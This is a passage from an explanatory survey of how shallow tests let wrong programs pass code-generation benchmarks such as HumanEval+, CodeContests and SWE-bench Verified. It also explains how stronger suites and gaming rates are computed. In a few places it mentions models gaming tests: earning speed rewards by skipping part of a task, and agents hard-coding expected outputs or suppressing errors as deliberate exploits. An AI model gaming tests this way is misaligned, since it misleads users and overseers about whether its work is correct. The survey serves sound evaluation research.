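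| Wrong program | `price(1, True)` | `price(5, False)` | `price(6, True)` | `price(6, False)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 20% off only above five tickets | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracts the $5 before the 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores membership | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Never gives 20% off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy method first picks `price(6, True)`, which catches three of the programs, and then `price(5, False)`, which catches the remaining one. It discards the other two tests.

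Liu and colleagues tried three requirements for the smaller suite. The first was branch coverage, meaning the suite had to run every branch of the code that the full suite runs. The second was to detect the same mutants, which are reference solutions with small changes, such as `<` replaced with `≤`. The third was to catch the same wrong programs written by language models. When they evaluated a model with this third kind of suite, they built the suite without that model's own programs, since a benchmark builder would not have a new model's mistakes in advance.

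The table shows GPT-4's results. Every reduced suite includes the original tests, and the last column counts how many of the 20 additional wrong programs each suite catches.

| Tests added to the originals | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score | Additional wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Chosen by coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Chosen by mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
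| Chosen by other models' wrong answers | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| Chosen by all three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| All | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

Coverage does badly because running a line is much easier than revealing that it is wrong. In the theater function, `price(6, False)` and `price(1, True)` together take both paths through both `if` statements, so branch coverage is complete. If `>= 5` is changed to `> 5`, the two calls still return 48 and 5, and both tests pass. Only an order of exactly five tickets exposes the change. To detect a fault, a test must run the faulty code with an input for which the fault alters a value, and the altered value must reach an output that the test checks. Coverage guarantees only that the code runs, so a test that checked nothing would reach the same coverage.

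A suite must include an order of five to detect the `> 5` mutant. But a suite with `price(1, True)`, `price(5, False)` and `price(6, False)` would still accept the program that subtracts the $5 too early, because none of its tests has a member buying five or more tickets. That program comes from misreading the specification, and changing one symbol in the correct code would not produce it. Mistakes like this help explain why real wrong answers were a better guide than mutants.

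The comparison somewhat favors the suite chosen using wrong answers, however. That suite adds about four tests per problem, while the suites chosen using coverage and mutants each add fewer than two. The wrong answers also came from language models of the same period as GPT-4, and those models may have made mistakes similar to GPT-4's. Mutants did not always do better than coverage, since the two kinds of suite gave StarCoder, another model, the same score. All the methods choose from the same 764 tests, so none can catch a wrong program that passes the full suite.

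### Adding tests to competition problems

Programming competition websites run contestants' programs on hidden tests. These tests are usually much more thorough than HumanEval's, but outsiders often cannot get them. Codeforces, one of the largest competition sites, shows only the beginning of any test longer than about 400 characters. Researchers who want to use the problems therefore have to write many of the tests themselves.

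Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, faced this problem when they assembled CodeContests, the dataset behind the AlphaCode programming system. Their method, like the later EvalPlus, altered existing inputs, for instance by changing numbers slightly or swapping characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They generated up to 200 more tests per problem, which raised the average from 12.4 to 203.7. They also removed evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and those whose tests all had the same expected output, since a program that always printed "YES" might pass them.

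To estimate the effect, Li and colleagues picked 50 problems that one of their smaller models had solved and read one accepted program for each. The share of accepted programs that were wrong was 62% without the added tests and filtering and 4% with them. Judging programs by reading them avoids relying on another test suite but limits the sample. Two wrong programs out of 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, and a reader can miss a subtle fault. The model also had up to a million attempts at each problem, and a stronger model or fewer attempts could give a different rate on the same tests.

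The 4% also leaves out programs that reach the right answer too slowly. Competition problems state a time limit, so these programs don't meet the specification either. Counting them, 46% of the accepted programs should have been rejected. The tests miss slow programs because slight changes to short inputs mostly produce other short inputs, which an inefficient program can handle.

*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later ran millions of human submissions through the CodeContests tests, which rejected 81.5% of the wrong programs and accepted 85.2% of the correct ones. The tests therefore accepted about 18% of wrong programs. This is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas the 4% is the share of passing programs that are wrong. The two can differ widely, depending on how many of the submitted programs are wrong. At these rates, 200 wrong and 100 correct programs would produce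 about 37 false accepts among 122 passes, or 30%. With 100 wrong and 900 correct programs, there would be about 18 false accepts among 785 passes, or 2%. The audit also included training problems, which Li and colleagues had not filtered to remove those with too few tests.

Altering inputs is riskier for competition problems than for HumanEval because their inputs must follow stricter rules. A problem might require a network without loops, and changing one number can create a loop. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether inputs are valid, as an EvalPlus contract does. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed the validators. For over 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least 90% of correct human submissions, partly because some inputs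 were invalid and partly because the tests accepted only one answer where several were right.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the 85.2% acceptance rate. If the tests for 4,000 problems rejected nine in ten correct programs, the average acceptance rate over all 10,166 problems could not exceed about 65%. Part of the difference probably arises because Cai and colleagues used checkers that accept any valid answer. They had also discarded programs that failed a problem's public examples.

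Wang and colleagues replaced the altered inputs with generators, programs that a model wrote for each problem to produce random, extreme or very large inputs. Cai and colleagues added feedback by running the generated tests on known correct and wrong programs, showing the model which programs the tests had misjudged, and letting it revise the generator up to three times. The share of wrong programs rejected rose from 89.4% to 90.9%, and the share of correct programs accepted from 86.0% to 89.4%.

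They measured these gains on the same programs that had supplied the feedback, so a suite could improve by fitting those programs, much as a patch can overfit its visible tests. The same concern applies to *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark whose partly expert-written tests correctly classify every program in its own collection. Leaving out the evaluated model's answers, as Liu and colleagues did, is a simple protection against such overfitting.

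### How many wrong programs and tests are enough

Another weakness of large collections of wrong programs is that most of the programs are easy to catch. Thousands of contestants may make the same obvious mistake while only a few make a subtle one, so a test suite can reject nearly every wrong program and still miss the subtle faults.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* by arranging the results in a matrix like the theater table, with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test. They then calculated the matrix's rank, the largest number of rows such that none is a sum of multiples of the others. The rank is also the largest number of columns with this property. If one column is the sum of two others, for example, its test gives no new information about the programs in the matrix.

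The rank therefore suggests how many wrong programs to keep, and it is an upper limit on the number of official tests needed. If the number of tests equals the rank and their columns are independent, they catch every program in the matrix and distinguish any two with different results. Fewer tests may be enough, as in the theater matrix, which has rank 4 but needs only two tests to catch all four programs and three to also distinguish them.

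Luo and colleagues used this method to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for test-generation methods. They collected wrong programs from C++ competition submissions that the official tests had rejected for giving a wrong answer. They removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, problems on which every wrong program failed the same test, and problems with a rank below 5. From the remaining programs, they chose ones with independent rows whose failed tests overlapped as little as possible. The benchmark has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, about 11 per problem.

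The best combination of model and method used Claude 4 and caught 63% of these programs. The method mattered more than the model. When the model wrote input generators and a known correct program supplied the outputs, the tests caught 58% with the fairly small Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 59% with the larger DeepSeek-V3. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote both the inputs and the outputs, the tests caught only 19%, in part because most of them were invalid.

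The 63% is not an estimate of how many wrong programs such tests catch in practice, because Luo and colleagues deliberately chose programs that are hard to catch. On 100 of the problems, they ran one set of generated tests on different collections of wrong programs. The tests caught nearly all the programs in the unfiltered collection but just over half of those in TC-Bench. Random samples of 20 wrong programs per problem gave results close to those of the unfiltered collection, so using fewer programs does not by itself lower the score.

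Another way to find incorrect programs that are hard to catch is to look at how far each one got through the official tests before failing, since later tests usually expose subtler faults. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) collected 200 rejected Codeforces submissions per problem and sorted them into easy, medium and hard by the first official test they failed.

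The rank depends on how programs behave on the official tests, so a fault that those tests never expose doesn't raise it. Dropping a program whose row is a combination of others loses no information about the official tests, but newly generated tests might catch every program in TC-Bench and miss the dropped one.

### Fewer false accepts, and more false rejects

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast programs. They needed stricter tests because, if a wrong program can pass, a model may earn a reward for speed by skipping part of the task. They started with CodeContests and had a language model write input generators from each problem statement and one correct human program. Each generator produced 15 inputs, and they kept the inputs only if at least two trusted human programs agreed on all 15 outputs.

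They measured the effect on a random sample of 300 problems, 257 of which received new tests. The known-wrong programs were Python submissions by human contestants that the dataset labels incorrect. The original tests accepted an average of 8.27% of a problem's wrong programs, and adding the new tests reduced this to 2.11%. Most problems had few false accepts even before the change, and the median fell from 0.60% to zero. The number of problems whose tests accepted more than 5% of the wrong programs fell from 81 to 27.

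Over the same 257 problems, the average share of correct programs that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. Chambon and colleagues examined individual problems to find out why. The share of programs accepted, before and after the new tests, was:

| Problem | Wrong programs | Correct programs | Main cause of the new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9% → 0% | 100% → 98.3% | Three "correct" programs had real bugs |
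| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.7% | More "correct" programs had real bugs |
| 97 | 27.6% → 0% | 100% → 48.0% | An input broke the problem's rules |
| 67 | 5.3% → 0% | 100% → 11.8% | The inputs were so large that correct programs ran out of time |

The tests for problem 103 clearly improved. For problems 97 and 67, the drop in false accepts is much less meaningful, because a test that fails most programs will also fail most of the wrong ones. The average of 2.11% includes such cases, so it probably overstates how much better the tests became at telling wrong programs from right ones.

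Chambon and colleagues filtered the tests before training on them. They removed tests on which more than 20% of correct programs ran out of time or more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong output, up to a limit for each problem. They then dropped any problem whose remaining tests rejected more than a quarter of the correct programs or accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. These steps make the remaining verdicts more reliable, but they also remove some problems that are hard to test. The 257-problem average has a similar bias because it leaves out problems for which the model could not produce usable tests. A closer study of 50 problems found ten with no new tests, and on one of those, 61% of the wrong programs passed.

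Human submissions are convenient because competition sites have collected millions of them with verdicts. But the verdicts come from official tests, so a wrong program that passed those tests is labeled "correct", as in problems 103 and 20. If a better test rejects the program, that counts as a false reject. Human contestants may also make different mistakes from language models, and they have little reason to hard-code expected outputs for tests they cannot see. A low false accept rate on their programs is therefore weak evidence that a suite would catch a coding agent's deliberate exploits.

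A builder can write such exploits by hand. For *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), researchers checked a held-out suite with 16 deliberately broken programs, including some with precomputed answers and others that suppressed errors. The suite missed one, which sorted the caller's list as a side effect. One test was meant to catch such changes, but it used a list that was already sorted. The researchers also found that only the visible tests covered error handling in one task, so they added held-out tests for it. Sixteen programs are too few to estimate a false accept rate, and they represent only the faults their authors thought of.

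## Strengthening the tests of real repository tasks

EvalPlus can add a thousand tests to a HumanEval problem because each test is a short input, such as a list of numbers. A test for a real software project may have to set up a database, build several objects and call code in several files before it can check anything. Researchers have still found ways to generate such tests, mostly for SWE-bench, the benchmark of issue reports from open-source Python projects.

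### From a merged pull request to a task

SWE-bench tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue report and changed at least one test file. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept only pull requests with at least one fail-to-pass test, which is a test that failed before and passed after. This left 2,294 tasks.

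The developers' fix becomes the gold patch. An AI system's patch succeeds if it passes the hidden fail-to-pass tests and still passes the benchmark's tests of existing behavior. The median task has 51 tests of existing behavior, but about 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

Most later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), human software engineers screened the tasks and removed those with underspecified issues or overly restrictive tests. This screening mainly prevents false rejects. A reviewer can spot an unfair test by comparing it with the issue, but to notice that a test is missing, they have to imagine a wrong patch that the existing tests would accept.

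The developers had little reason to write such tests, because they were confirming that one particular fix worked. A benchmark uses the same tests to judge other patches, which may contain different mistakes. In the theater example, a test with an order of six tickets would confirm a developer's fix to the group discount but miss the common mistake at exactly five.

SWE-bench's tests can therefore be shallow even though they are hidden. Since the agent doesn't run them as it works, a patch that passes them but fails a stronger suite is usually an ordinary mistake, like GPT-4's extra failures on HumanEval+.

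### Comparing a model's patch with the gold patch

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

They first ran all of each project's existing tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, and a patch can break something that another test file checks. Not counting failures that concerned only coding style, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

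PatchDiff looks for mistakes that the projects' own tests miss by trying to generate a test that gives different results on the model's patch and the gold patch. It first traces which functions lead from the existing tests to the changed code, and selects up to ten of them. It then gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each such test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

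PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), but a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be right. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating an ordinary point. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error for ordinary points, but it also allowed points that do have imaginary coordinates, which the gold patch still rejects.

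In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved certain figures to a file. The crash came from the canvas, the object that displays the figure. CodeStory's patch saves the figure without its canvas, so the canvas is missing when the user reloads the figure. With the gold patch, the canvas remains accessible. The issue's only requirement is that the crash stop, which doesn't determine which behavior is right.

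Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from these results that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. The 11.0% figure counts every undecided patch as right. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%, so the estimate depends heavily on how one reads incomplete issue reports.

### UTBoost: new tests and a repaired log parser

Each of PatchDiff's tests targets one model's patch. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *UTBoost* to add tests that would also apply to future patches. For each task, GPT-4o uses the issue, the original tests and the project's code to choose a file for new tests, then a function or class, then a range of lines, and writes tests to add there. UTBoost runs them on the gold patch and on every submitted patch that passed the original tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers read the code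 to decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

In one task, the plotting library seaborn had to fit a curve to points with missing values. The original test covered only data with values missing from both the x and y coordinates. UTBoost added a test with values missing only from x. An IBM agent's patch failed the new test because it removed missing values from each coordinate separately and then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths.

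Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in how SWE-bench records results. The benchmark extracts test names and outcomes from the text that a project's tests print. In Django, one result can take up two lines, with the test's name on the first and a description followed by "ok" on the second. The original parser took whatever preceded "ok" as the name, so it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362". With the wrong name recorded, the benchmark can fail to detect that the real test failed. A repaired parser corrected the lists of expected results for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset.

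The new tests and the repaired parser made separate contributions to the number of wrong patches found:

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Found with the repaired parser | 64 | 79 |
| Found with either | 176 | 169 |

The study's total of 345 wrong patches is the sum of the two figures in the bottom row. On Lite, the parser found only six patches that the new tests had not. On Verified, it accounts for 77 of the 169. The original tests would have rejected those 77 if the benchmark had read their results correctly.

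The new tests showed weaknesses in only 26 of Verified's 500 tasks. On those 26, they rejected 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%). That rate covers only tasks already known to have weak tests, so it is not a gaming rate for the whole benchmark. UTBoost can find a weakness only if a patch submitted by an agent exposes it, so it cannot find any in tasks that no agent has passed.

### SWE-ABS: inventing plausible wrong patches

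In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) addressed this limitation by having a model deliberately write wrong patches. Boxi Yu led both this project and UTBoost.

SWE-ABS begins with ordinary test generation, in which GPT-5 uses the issue, the gold patch and the original tests to write a broader set of tests that the gold patch passes. Because GPT-5 has seen the gold patch, its tests may require details that the issue never mentions. GPT-5 therefore reviews the tests for exact error messages, unnecessary ordering and other details specific to the gold patch, and loosens the tests that contain them. For example, one generated test for Astropy, an astronomy library, compared an error message word for word. The looser version checks that the message includes "expected", "found", "first column" and the relevant column names.

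SWE-ABS then looks for relevant code that the new tests do not run. It uses program slicing, which starts from the lines that a patch changed and follows their connections to other lines. A backward slice contains the lines that affect the changed ones, and a forward slice contains the lines that the changed ones affect. If a patch changed the line in the theater function that takes 20% off, the backward slice would include the calculation of the full price, and the forward slice would include the line that returns the final price. SWE-ABS follows connections only within the same function or class, then prompts GPT-5 to write tests that run any relevant lines the new tests missed.

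A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault, so SWE-ABS next creates mutants, which are altered versions of the gold patch. GPT-5 writes up to two, meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three AI judgments determines whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. In a sample of 100 mutants, the verdicts on behavior matched human verdicts 98% of the time.

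If a wrong mutant passes all the tests so far, GPT-5 writes a test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails. If a mutant behaves the same as the gold patch but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test. In one task, the issue asked Astropy to accept any mix of upper and lower case for "NO", which marks a missing value in some data files. The existing tests used only "NO" and "no", so a mutant that accepted those but not "No" passed them.

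### The Django password example

Yu, Cao and colleagues use a change to Django to illustrate how the original tests can miss a fault. Django has a command that opens `psql`, the command-line program for the PostgreSQL database. Bowring, in *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, proposed passing the password to `psql` in an environment variable, a named value that one program can hand to another. Here are the relevant lines of the gold patch and of a patch written by an agent:

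```
# Gold patch
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# Agent's patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The gold patch converts the password to text with `str()`, but the agent's patch doesn't. If the password is the text `'secret'`, both patches set the environment variable to `'secret'`. If it is the number 123456, the gold patch sets the variable to the text `'123456'`, while the agent's patch sets it to the number. Python's `subprocess.run`, which starts the other program, accepts only text in environment variables, so the agent's version would fail in real use when the password is a number.

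The original tests use only text passwords. Even a numeric password might not have caused a failure, because Django's test replaces `subprocess.run` with a stand-in that records the password without starting a program. SWE-ABS added a test that uses a numeric password and checks that the recorded value is text. The new test rejected 25 patches that had passed the original tests.

It is debatable whether those 25 patches are wrong. Bowring's proposal does not mention numeric passwords. Django's earlier code called a method that numbers do not have when it prepared text for a password file, so a numeric password would probably have failed before the change too. However, a careful programmer might know that environment variables must be text and convert the password to text as a precaution, as Django's own developers did. The new test checks a sensible property of the gold patch, but an agent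 with only the issue and the old code could reasonably have missed it.

### How many patches SWE-ABS rejects

Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 failed the new ones, a gaming rate of 19.8%. TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

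The researchers also measured how much each stage contributed. They call a task strengthened if at least one patch that passed the task's original tests fails the new ones.

| Tests included | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial generated tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus tests for relevant code not yet run | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Plus tests based on mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

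Most of the effect comes from asking a capable model for more tests. Targeting code that no test had run adds little, which fits what EvalPlus found about coverage, and using the mutants adds considerably more. The result is not specific to GPT-5. On a random sample of 50 tasks, SWE-ABS strengthened 31 with the open-weight model GLM-4.7, the same number as with GPT-5, although the average drop was smaller (15.9 points instead of 19.4).

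A suite can also reject more patches because its tests are unfair, so the researchers read the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, they found tests that still required incidental details of the gold patch. One of these tasks was for pytest, a testing tool that could crash when displaying binary data. The gold patch shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required every patch to do the same, although the issue specified no such limit.

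Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating the results above. When they repeated the calculation without these tasks' new tests, the average drop shrank from 14.56 to 11.22 points, and the number of rejected patches fell from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of those that had passed. The corrected tests for the 53 tasks therefore account for 501 rejections, nearly a quarter of the total.

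The researchers report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with over-specific tests (53 of 500), not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. The share of the 2,184 rejected patches that were correct remains unknown. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, but they had no category for correct patches. They also counted the numeric password case as an error, whereas Wang, Pradel and Liu, who judged patches against the issue, might well have called it undecided.

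### Harder tasks do not guarantee stronger tests

SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark in four programming languages. The best agent in the study scored 45.9% on it, compared with 78.8% on Verified, but the lower score does not mean that Pro's tests are strict. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 sampled Pro tasks (64.7%), compared with 251 of 500 Verified tasks (50.2%). The average drop in score was also slightly larger on Pro, at 16.5 points.

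These percentages are not directly comparable. The Pro sample includes only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the Verified figure covers all 500 tasks, including any that no agent had passed and that therefore could not count as strengthened. This difference makes Pro's tests look weaker. But the researchers had patches from only 13 agents for Pro, compared with 30 for Verified, so they had fewer chances to find a wrong patch on each task.

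The comparison shows that a difficult benchmark can have many weak tests, but not which benchmark has weaker ones. Difficulty depends largely on how much code an agent must understand and change. Pro's tests, like Verified's, come from pull requests, where developers wrote them to confirm their own fixes.

### PROBE: finding the gaps before writing tests

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the work. Their system, PROBE, uses mutants to find what the original tests fail to check before it writes tests for those gaps.

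PROBE makes mutants of each gold patch by applying 32 kinds of small mechanical change, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, and by prompting GPT-5 mini for ten plausible but wrong versions. After removing duplicates and versions that seem equivalent to the gold patch, it runs the original tests on the rest. At least one mutant passed them in 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%). Mutants from GPT-5 mini passed in 380 tasks, compared with 50 for the mechanical ones.

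The 77% describes what the tests would allow, not how often agents make such mistakes, and some of the mutants may be harmless. The figure also depends on how many wrong patches one tries. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, made fewer attempts per task and found wrong patches that passed the tests for 14 of 49 Verified tasks.

Li, Xu and colleagues read a sample of 77 tasks to see why the mutants had passed. In 43, the tests covered too few kinds of input. In 15, they skipped one of the paths through the changed code, and in 13 they ran the right code but checked too little of the result. In the other six, they ignored the surrounding environment, such as a database password that was already set.

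For each mutant that passes, GPT-5 mini writes tests to expose it. PROBE keeps a test only if it meets three conditions:

- The gold patch passes the test.
- At least one mutant that survived the original tests fails it.
- Rewritten versions of the gold patch that behave identically, for example with different variable names or a different kind of loop, also pass it.

A model then removes remaining tests that seem tied to the gold patch. Of 1,316 candidate tests, 1,014 passed the checks for over-specific tests, and these cover 211 tasks.

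Rajan's audit shows why it is important to run each test on the gold patch. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote additional tests for 11 tasks with weak tests, and 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result failed on the gold patch. One had the purpose of Django's `escape` function backwards. An AI judge that read the tests without running them had classified 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired. After Rajan discarded the tests that failed on the gold patch, only three tasks remained repaired, though letting the model try again raised this to nine.

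The third condition is more limited. Renaming a variable or rewriting a loop doesn't change the gold patch's behavior, so this condition can expose tests that depend on how the code is written, but not tests that require unnecessary behavior. For example, every rewritten version of the pytest patch would still shorten the text to 42 characters, so catching a test that requires that length depends on the AI screening.

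PROBE's tests rejected 329 patches from the top ten agents, about 8.5% of those that had passed the original tests, and lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. One rejected patch, from TRAE, was for an issue that asked Django to change one of the codes its `escape` function substitutes for special characters. The patch changed `escape` but not `urlize`, which turns web addresses into links and relies on those codes. The original tests checked only `escape`, while PROBE's test ran both functions and checked the resulting link.

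Li, Xu and colleagues inspected 66 rejected patches and judged them all invalid, although they mention one ambiguous rejection elsewhere. In Wang, Pradel and Liu's study, by contrast, 51 of 77 patches were undecided. PROBE's filters may explain part of the difference, but PROBE also treats the gold patch as the authority on what the developers intended, which leaves fewer cases open.

### How stronger tests change the leaderboard

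PROBE and SWE-ABS retested several of the same agents. For comparison, Li, Xu and colleagues also reran UTBoost with GPT-5 mini. The table gives SWE-bench Verified scores, in percent, for seven agents whose original scores match in the two studies.

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost, rerun | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
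| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2 | 73.4 | 66.2 | 58.0 |
| Harness AI | 74.8 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 60.4 |

SWE-ABS lowers these scores by an average of 14.8 points, about twice PROBE's 7.3. PROBE misses many wrong patches, SWE-ABS rejects many correct ones, or both. PROBE writes tests only where a mutant has exposed a gap and automatically discards more of them, whereas SWE-ABS starts with a broad set of tests from a stronger model. Inspecting the patches that SWE-ABS rejects and PROBE accepts would show which explanation matters more.

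PROBE probably misses some faults. Across the top ten agents, it rejected 329 patches and the UTBoost rerun rejected 129, but only 14 patches were in both groups. Unless most of UTBoost's rejections are mistaken, each method misses many faults that the other finds.

The two larger suites agree much more on the agents' order than on their scores. Both put six of the seven agents in the same order, with Harness AI ahead of the June version of TRAE, reversing the original order of those two. The only difference is TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which stays first with PROBE but falls to third with SWE-ABS. The agreement is encouraging, but both systems relied on gold patches and related OpenAI models, so they may share some errors. Some of the gaps between agents are also tiny, such as ACoder's lead over Atlassian with PROBE, which is 0.2 points, or one task.

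Such small gaps also make the number of agents that change rank a poor measure of how much a leaderboard has changed. All 30 agents in the SWE-ABS study changed rank, but 24 also did so under UTBoost's original tests, which lowered the average score by only 0.7 points. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, is more informative, and it was 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for SWE-ABS. SWE-ABS left the overall order recognizable but moved some agents many places. One using Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from eighth to second, and the June version of TRAE fell from seventh to 18th.

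## Computing a gaming rate

The tests that SWE-ABS added rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed, a gaming rate of 19.8%. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points, which is smaller because it divides the same 2,184 patches by all 15,000 attempts (30 agents on 500 tasks each).

### Three figures from the same counts

Let S mean that a program passes every shallow test, and let C mean that it passes every comprehensive test. Write n(…) for a number of programs and P(…) for a share of all programs. Suppose that a model writes one program for each of 200 tasks, with these results:

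| | Passes C | Fails C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes S** | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| **Fails S** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 125 | 75 | 200 |

Three figures describe the gap between the suites:

- The gaming rate is n(S and not C) / n(S) = 30/150 = 20%.
- The all-task rate has the same numerator but divides by every task, so it is 30/200 = 15%.
- The difference in solve rates is P(S) − P(C) = 75% − 62.5% = 12.5 percentage points.

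To see how the last two are related, split each solve rate into two parts:

P(S) = P(S and C) + P(S and not C)

P(C) = P(S and C) + P(not S and C)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

P(S) − P(C) = P(S and not C) − P(not S and C).

The difference therefore equals the all-task rate only when no program fails S and passes C. In the example, five programs (2.5% of the total) fail S and pass C, so the difference is 15 − 2.5 = 12.5 percentage points.

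If the comprehensive suite contains all the shallow tests, every program that passes it also passes the shallow suite. HumanEval+ includes the original HumanEval tests, so GPT-4's drop of 12.2 points there is also its all-task rate. With separate suites, as in SpecBench, a program might pass every held-out test but fail a visible test of a feature that none of them uses, so the drop and the all-task rate can differ. Researchers can make them equal by counting a program as correct only if it passes both suites, which in the example lowers the number of correct programs from 125 to 120.

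When the suites are separate, the two published scores alone don't determine the gaming rate. If programs for 200 tasks score 75% on S and 62.5% on C, then 150 passed S and 125 passed C, so at least 25 of those that passed S failed C. All 75 programs that failed C might have passed S, so the gaming rate is between 16.7% and 50%.

### Choosing a denominator

A developer can use the gaming rate to judge how far to trust a program that has passed the shallow tests, while the all-task rate measures how much false accepts inflate a benchmark score. *Countdown-Code* argues for dividing by the number of programs that pass, because dividing by all tasks gives a model that fails every visible test a rate of zero, as if it were resistant to gaming. The gaming rate for such a model is undefined, since the denominator is zero.

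Papers do not always describe their denominators correctly. Ahmed and colleagues define their overfitting rate as a share of total instances, but their 21.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test. As a share of all 449 issues, the rate would be 11.1%.

A third possible denominator is the number of wrong programs, which Cai and colleagues used in their audit of CodeContests. In the example, 30 of the 75 programs that fail C pass S, which is 40%. This share can move in the opposite direction from the gaming rate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that, among programs that passed HumanEval's tests, a larger share failed HumanEval+ when the model was weaker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same two suites but divides by the number of wrong programs, and the share of these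 that passed HumanEval rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model writes 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, and 2% of the wrong ones pass. Its gaming rate is 18/118, or 15%. If a strong model writes 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, and 30% of the wrong ones pass, its gaming rate is 30/930, or 3%. The tests miss a much larger share of the strong model's wrong programs, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are more likely to be correct.

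### Thresholds and the pass-rate gap

The pass-rate gap is based on the share of tests a program passes, whereas all the figures so far are based on whether it passes the whole suite. Zhao and colleagues compute the gap for each program in SpecBench as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

The table shows four invented programs, with 10 visible and 100 held-out tests.

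| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Counts as gaming? | Pass-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 100 | no | 0 points |
| X | 10 | 99 | yes | 1 point |
| Y | 10 | 0 | yes | 100 points |
| Z | 9 | 40 | no, because it fails a visible test | 50 points |

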